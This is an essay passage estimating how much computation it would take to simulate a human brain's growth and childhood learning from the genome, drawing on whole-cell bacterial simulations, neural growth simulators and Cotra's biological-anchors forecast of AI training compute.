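A scan records a brain that has already grown and learned. Someone who had only a genome would need to simulate both the growth and the learning. The number of operations for the growth is

number of cells × seconds of growth × operations per cell per second.

The first two numbers are roughly known. Estimates of the third differ enormously, because it depends on how closely the simulation follows the chemistry inside each cell.

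### Simulating the simplest cell

The most detailed evidence comes from JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to little more than the genes it needs to live. It has 493 genes and about 543,000 letters of DNA, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*. At two bits per letter, its genome takes up 136 kilobytes.

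In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the cell's whole life cycle as it grows, copies its DNA and divides. Their model tracks individual proteins and RNA molecules moving through a grid of 10-nanometre cubes. It calculates metabolism with equations for the amounts of small molecules, and uses a separate simulation for the chromosome's movement. On average, the length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

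The simulation relied on years of measurements of the cell's chemistry and on microscope images that constrained how its membrane grew, so it was not computed from the DNA alone. Nobody knows how the real cell separates its two copies of the chromosome, so the model pushes them apart with an artificial force. Brenner hoped to compute a mouse from its DNA and some initial conditions, but nobody can yet do this even for a bacterium with 493 genes.

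Each cycle took four to six days on two graphics processors, and the 50 cycles used 15,000 processor-hours in total, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). That is 300 processor-hours per cycle, or about 170 seconds of processor time for each second of the cell's life. ScienceBlog identifies the processors as Nvidia A100s, which can do about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at single precision. So:

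170 × 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per cell per second

Simulating one tiny bacterium in real time would therefore take three times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match what a human brain can do. Processors rarely reach their top speed, so the simulation may have used a tenth as many operations or fewer, but running it would still require the same processors.

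An earlier model of another bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, needed much less computing power, partly because it did not give the molecules realistic positions in space. The model split the cell's workings into 28 modules and ran each one separately for a second of simulated time before combining the results. One cell division took ten hours on a cluster of 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell needs, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. If each core did 10¹⁰ operations per second, the simulation needed about 10¹² operations per cell per second.

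*Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how to model all of JCVI-syn3A in more detail using molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces between atoms or small clusters of atoms. These simulations typically advance by about 20 femtoseconds per step (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). At that rate, one cell cycle would take 3 × 10¹⁷ steps.

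### From a bacterium to a brain

Nobody has simulated a human cell through its whole life in this way, let alone a brain. We can get a very rough figure by scaling up the work of Thornburg and colleagues, on these assumptions:

1. The brain has 10¹¹ neurons. The simulation leaves out its other cells and the rest of the body.
2. The average neuron exists for 20 weeks before birth, or 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds. The progenitors that came earlier add little. If the number of cells doubles every two days, for example, all the earlier stages together cost only as much as about three days of the final population.
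3. A human cell has a volume of 1,000 cubic micrometres, about 30,000 times that of the bacterium.
4. The number of operations grows in proportion to a cell's volume.

The neurons then live through about 10¹⁸ cell-seconds before birth, and simulating each cell-second takes 3 × 10¹⁵ × 30,000 ≈ 10²⁰ operations, for a total of 10³⁸ FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the theoretical speed of the Colossus cluster, simulating the growth of one newborn's brain would take about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

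This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A neuron with long branches has a much larger volume than 1,000 cubic micrometres, and human cells have internal compartments and tightly packed DNA that the bacterium lacks. But a programmer could track amounts of most molecules instead of following each one. Suppose a human cell could be simulated like *Mycoplasma genitalium*, with the work growing in proportion to the number of genes. With 20,000 genes instead of 525, each cell would take about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, and the brain would take 5 × 10³¹ FLOP up to birth. Colossus would still need 16,000 years to do this. This second estimate is probably too low, because a growing axon depends on differences in chemistry between its tip and the cell body.

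Even with a fast enough computer, researchers would need to know how quickly thousands of human proteins react with one another. Thornburg and colleagues could rely on measurements of an unusually simple and well-studied cell, but nobody has measured the equivalent rates for most human proteins in a developing brain.

### Replacing chemistry with rules

Simulating growth takes far less computing power if the programmer describes only what cells do, not the chemistry behind it. Thousands of reactions help the tip of an axon turn towards a chemical cue, but a program can replace them with the rule "turn towards the higher concentration". Similar rules can make a cell divide, migrate or grow a branch.

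Cx3D, which Frederic Zubler and Rodney Douglas described in 2009, is a simulator of this kind. In 2013, Zubler and colleagues used it to grow a small layered patch of cortex from a single progenitor cell. Every cell carried the same artificial genome, a set of instructions that determined when the cell would divide, move and send out branches. The simulation shows that cells following the same short code can build something like cortical layers without a map of the result. But the researchers wrote that code from what they knew about real cortex, so the simulation doesn't show how to get such instructions from DNA.

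A more recent simulator, *BioDynaMo* (2020), can handle far more cells. Its neuroscience example grows pyramidal neurons out of many small pieces. At each step, a growing dendrite's direction depends on the local gradient of a growth factor, its previous direction, and chance. The largest version described has 5,000 neurons made of nine million pieces, and its 500 steps correspond to about three weeks of growth in a rat.

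The resulting neurons have realistic shapes, but the programmers supplied much of the plan. They placed two growth factors in the tissue in gradients that stayed fixed throughout the run. In a real embryo, cells have to produce such gradients, and the gradients change as the tissue grows. The programmers also tuned the rules to produce pyramidal cells. The example covers how dendrites branch and doesn't include growing a working circuit.

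The simulator can run models much larger than 5,000 neurons. *High-Performance and Scalable Agent-Based Simulation with BioDynaMo* (2023) reports a run with 1.72 billion cells on one machine with 72 processor cores, at 4.24 seconds per step. Those cells only sorted into groups, which is much simpler than growing branches. In other tests, a step with a billion cells or pieces took between 6.4 and 38 seconds.

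These speeds allow another rough estimate. At 10¹⁰ operations per core per second, updating one piece takes between 5,000 and 27,000 operations, so say 10,000. If each of 10¹¹ neurons consists of 10,000 pieces, to leave room for axons as well as dendrites, a whole brain has 10¹⁵ pieces. Five years of growth take about 43,000 steps if 500 steps cover three weeks. The total is

10¹⁵ × 43,000 × 10,000 ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP,

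or less, because most pieces don't exist at the start. A supercomputer that sustained 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could do this in five days. Memory would be a bigger problem. At 100 bytes per piece, the growing brain would take up 100,000 terabytes, more than ten times what Sandberg and Bostrom allow for the finished network.

Kurzweil's million lines can also be compared with the length of rules written by people. In 2020 the pyramidal cell model took 361 lines of code, and *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) gives a version with 127. If each of the few thousand types of neuron that Byrnes expects needed about as much code, the total would be several hundred thousand lines. That is surprisingly close to Kurzweil's figure, but it leaves out the simulator's own code and covers only the shape of the dendrites. Rules for migration,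 axons, synapses and learning could take many times more.

A simulation that needs less computing power therefore relies less on the genome. In the chemical version, the DNA sequence could in principle be an input, and changing a letter would change the simulated brain. The version with rules is instead built from what biologists have learned by watching brains grow, so a changed letter can affect the simulation only if someone has already found out which rule it alters.

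### The cost of a childhood

A newborn's brain has most of its neurons but few of its skills. To find the cost of learning, we can multiply the operations needed to run the brain for one second by the number of seconds it spends growing up. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Stopping at age 18 would reduce this by less than half. As with a scanned brain, the result depends far more on how much computing power we assume it takes to run the brain. The table shows the estimates for growth and learning together.

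| What the computer simulates | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Growth up to birth, following molecules in space | 10³⁸ |
| Growth up to birth, with chemistry in modules | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Five years of growth, by rules | 4 × 10²³ |
| 32 years of learning at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ |
| 32 years of learning at 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (spiking neurons, with synapses updated only when spikes arrive) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 32 years of learning at 10²¹ FLOP/s (detailed electrophysiology) | 10³⁰ |

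Simulating a brain's growth takes about as much computing power as simulating its education if simple rules are good enough, but more than even the highest education estimate in the table if the simulation has to follow the chemistry. Growth and education also overlap, because most synapses form after birth and the brain's activity helps determine which ones survive. A programmer would therefore have to run both simulations together for the brain's first few years, along with a simulated body and surroundings, which would need computing power not included in the table.

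An upbringing needs to succeed only once, since anyone can copy the resulting software, but that could take many attempts. A mistake in the rules for the language areas might not show until the simulated child failed to talk at two. Simulating two years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, so a thousand such attempts would require 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 60 times as much as one complete upbringing.

### Cotra's genome anchor

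Someone who didn't have the human genome would also have to find one that works. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) comes close to estimating how much computing this search would take. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the computing needed to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one that could make the economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra based the estimates on six biological comparisons, or anchors.

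The lifetime anchor starts from the total operations a human brain performs from birth to age 32, the same sum as for the childhood above. The evolution anchor uses all the computing that animals' nervous systems did while humans evolved. Three other anchors assume a neural network that runs at about the speed of a human brain, with as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as AI networks of that speed usually have. The genome anchor assumes the same speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

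Except for the lifetime and evolution anchors, the estimates use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, and Cotra's estimate is centred on 10¹⁶. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Training requires K × P^α trials of H seconds each, where P is the number of parameters. The values K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 come from experience with existing networks.

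For the genome anchor, P is about 7.5 × 10⁸, which gives 2.1 × 10¹⁰ trials. The horizon is long, because evolution could tell whether a genome was any good only after an animal had lived for a while. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes it as multiple years in its summary of the forecast. Even with a horizon of one year:

10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁷) × (2.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7 × 10³³ FLOP

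The forecast used ranges of values instead of single numbers, and its median for the genome anchor was about 3 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. It gave this anchor a weight of 10 per cent and all six anchors together 90 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for the possibility that none of them was right.

The genome anchor's estimate is about three billion times the computation needed to simulate a childhood at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because its formula covers 21 billion trials, each about as long as part of a life, to find good values for the parameters. Someone who starts with a real human genome already has the result of evolution's search and needs to simulate only one life. We therefore shouldn't use the genome anchor to estimate the computation needed to grow a brain from the genome we have, since it shows how much computation it might take to rediscover something like a genome.

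### Is a genome like a set of parameters?

The formula's trial count comes from networks that use each parameter fairly directly. Cotra estimates that such a network would perform between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per parameter per second when running at human speed. A network with one parameter for each byte of the genome and 10¹⁶ operations per second would perform about 13 million per parameter, which Cotra acknowledges is a much more extreme ratio. Such a ratio is possible if a few parameters generate a much larger network, as in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, but their short codes took far more training to find than ordinary weights did. So a rule that predicts the training needs of ordinary networks may be badly wrong for compact ones.

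A deeper objection is that a genome is more like the settings that programmers choose before training a network, such as its layout and learning rule, than like the trained network's parameters. Those parameters contain what the network has learned, and in a brain that information is mostly in the synapses. On this comparison, one training run corresponds to one lifetime, and evolution corresponds to programmers trying different settings between runs. The computation needed to produce a capable brain would then be the computation needed to simulate one childhood, multiplied by the number of settings somebody had to try.

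This seems a better match for how people learn, since no gene contains the rules of chess. But it slightly understates the genome's role, because the genome also specifies many innate behaviours, and programmers usually choose dozens of settings, not hundreds of millions. The computing power needed also depends on how well programmers choose. Engineers can study a failed run and work out what went wrong, whereas evolution had to try changes blindly.

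The anchor depends much less on the length of the genome than on the horizon, which is how long the model takes to get useful feedback. Counting only the roughly 50 million bytes that seem to be functional, instead of all 750 million, would reduce the training computation by a factor of nine. Shortening the horizon from a year to a minute would reduce it by a factor of more than 500,000.

### How the forecast has held up

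The forecast as a whole put the arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander blames this mainly on Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but the real figure was about three. Together with faster growth in the computing used, this meant that effective computing power, which counts both hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one.

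Those figures come from a report card that John Crox published in 2025 on Tom Davidson's later version of the model. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's version predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043. The low estimate for algorithmic progress relied mostly on one paper about how quickly the computing power needed for image recognition had fallen. Cotra had said this part of the forecast got the least research.

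Alexander thinks the choice of anchors did little harm, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and removing all but the most plausible one hardly changes the date. This argument supports the average but not the genome anchor in particular. Other critics reply that estimating the amount of computing needed was the hard part, and that correcting the growth rates doesn't show that the forecast got that amount right.

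The computing power used to train current models gives some idea of how far off the genome anchor may be. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards. A reply to that post notes that the largest models may have used more.

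The genome anchor's median is 30 million times higher than 10²⁶. Part of the gap is due to progress since 2020. If training has become three times more efficient every year for six years, 3 × 10³³ falls to about 4 × 10³⁰, which is still 40,000 times higher. It seems much likelier that the anchor is too high than that today's models are that far from transformative, since they can already do many tasks that take a person hours. The anchor assumes that it takes a year or so to find out whether a change to a model was an improvement, but a language model spends most of its training predicting text that people have already written, and gets feedback on every word.

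A simulated childhood seems to need little computation by the same standard. It would take a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a fifth at 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A company can finish training in months because thousands of processors work on different pieces of text at once, but one child's experiences have to come in order, since what the child does today depends on what happened yesterday. Extra processors help only if they make each simulated second run faster, and communication between chips limits that speedup. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, 1/120 of real time, 32 years of experience would take more than 3,800 years.
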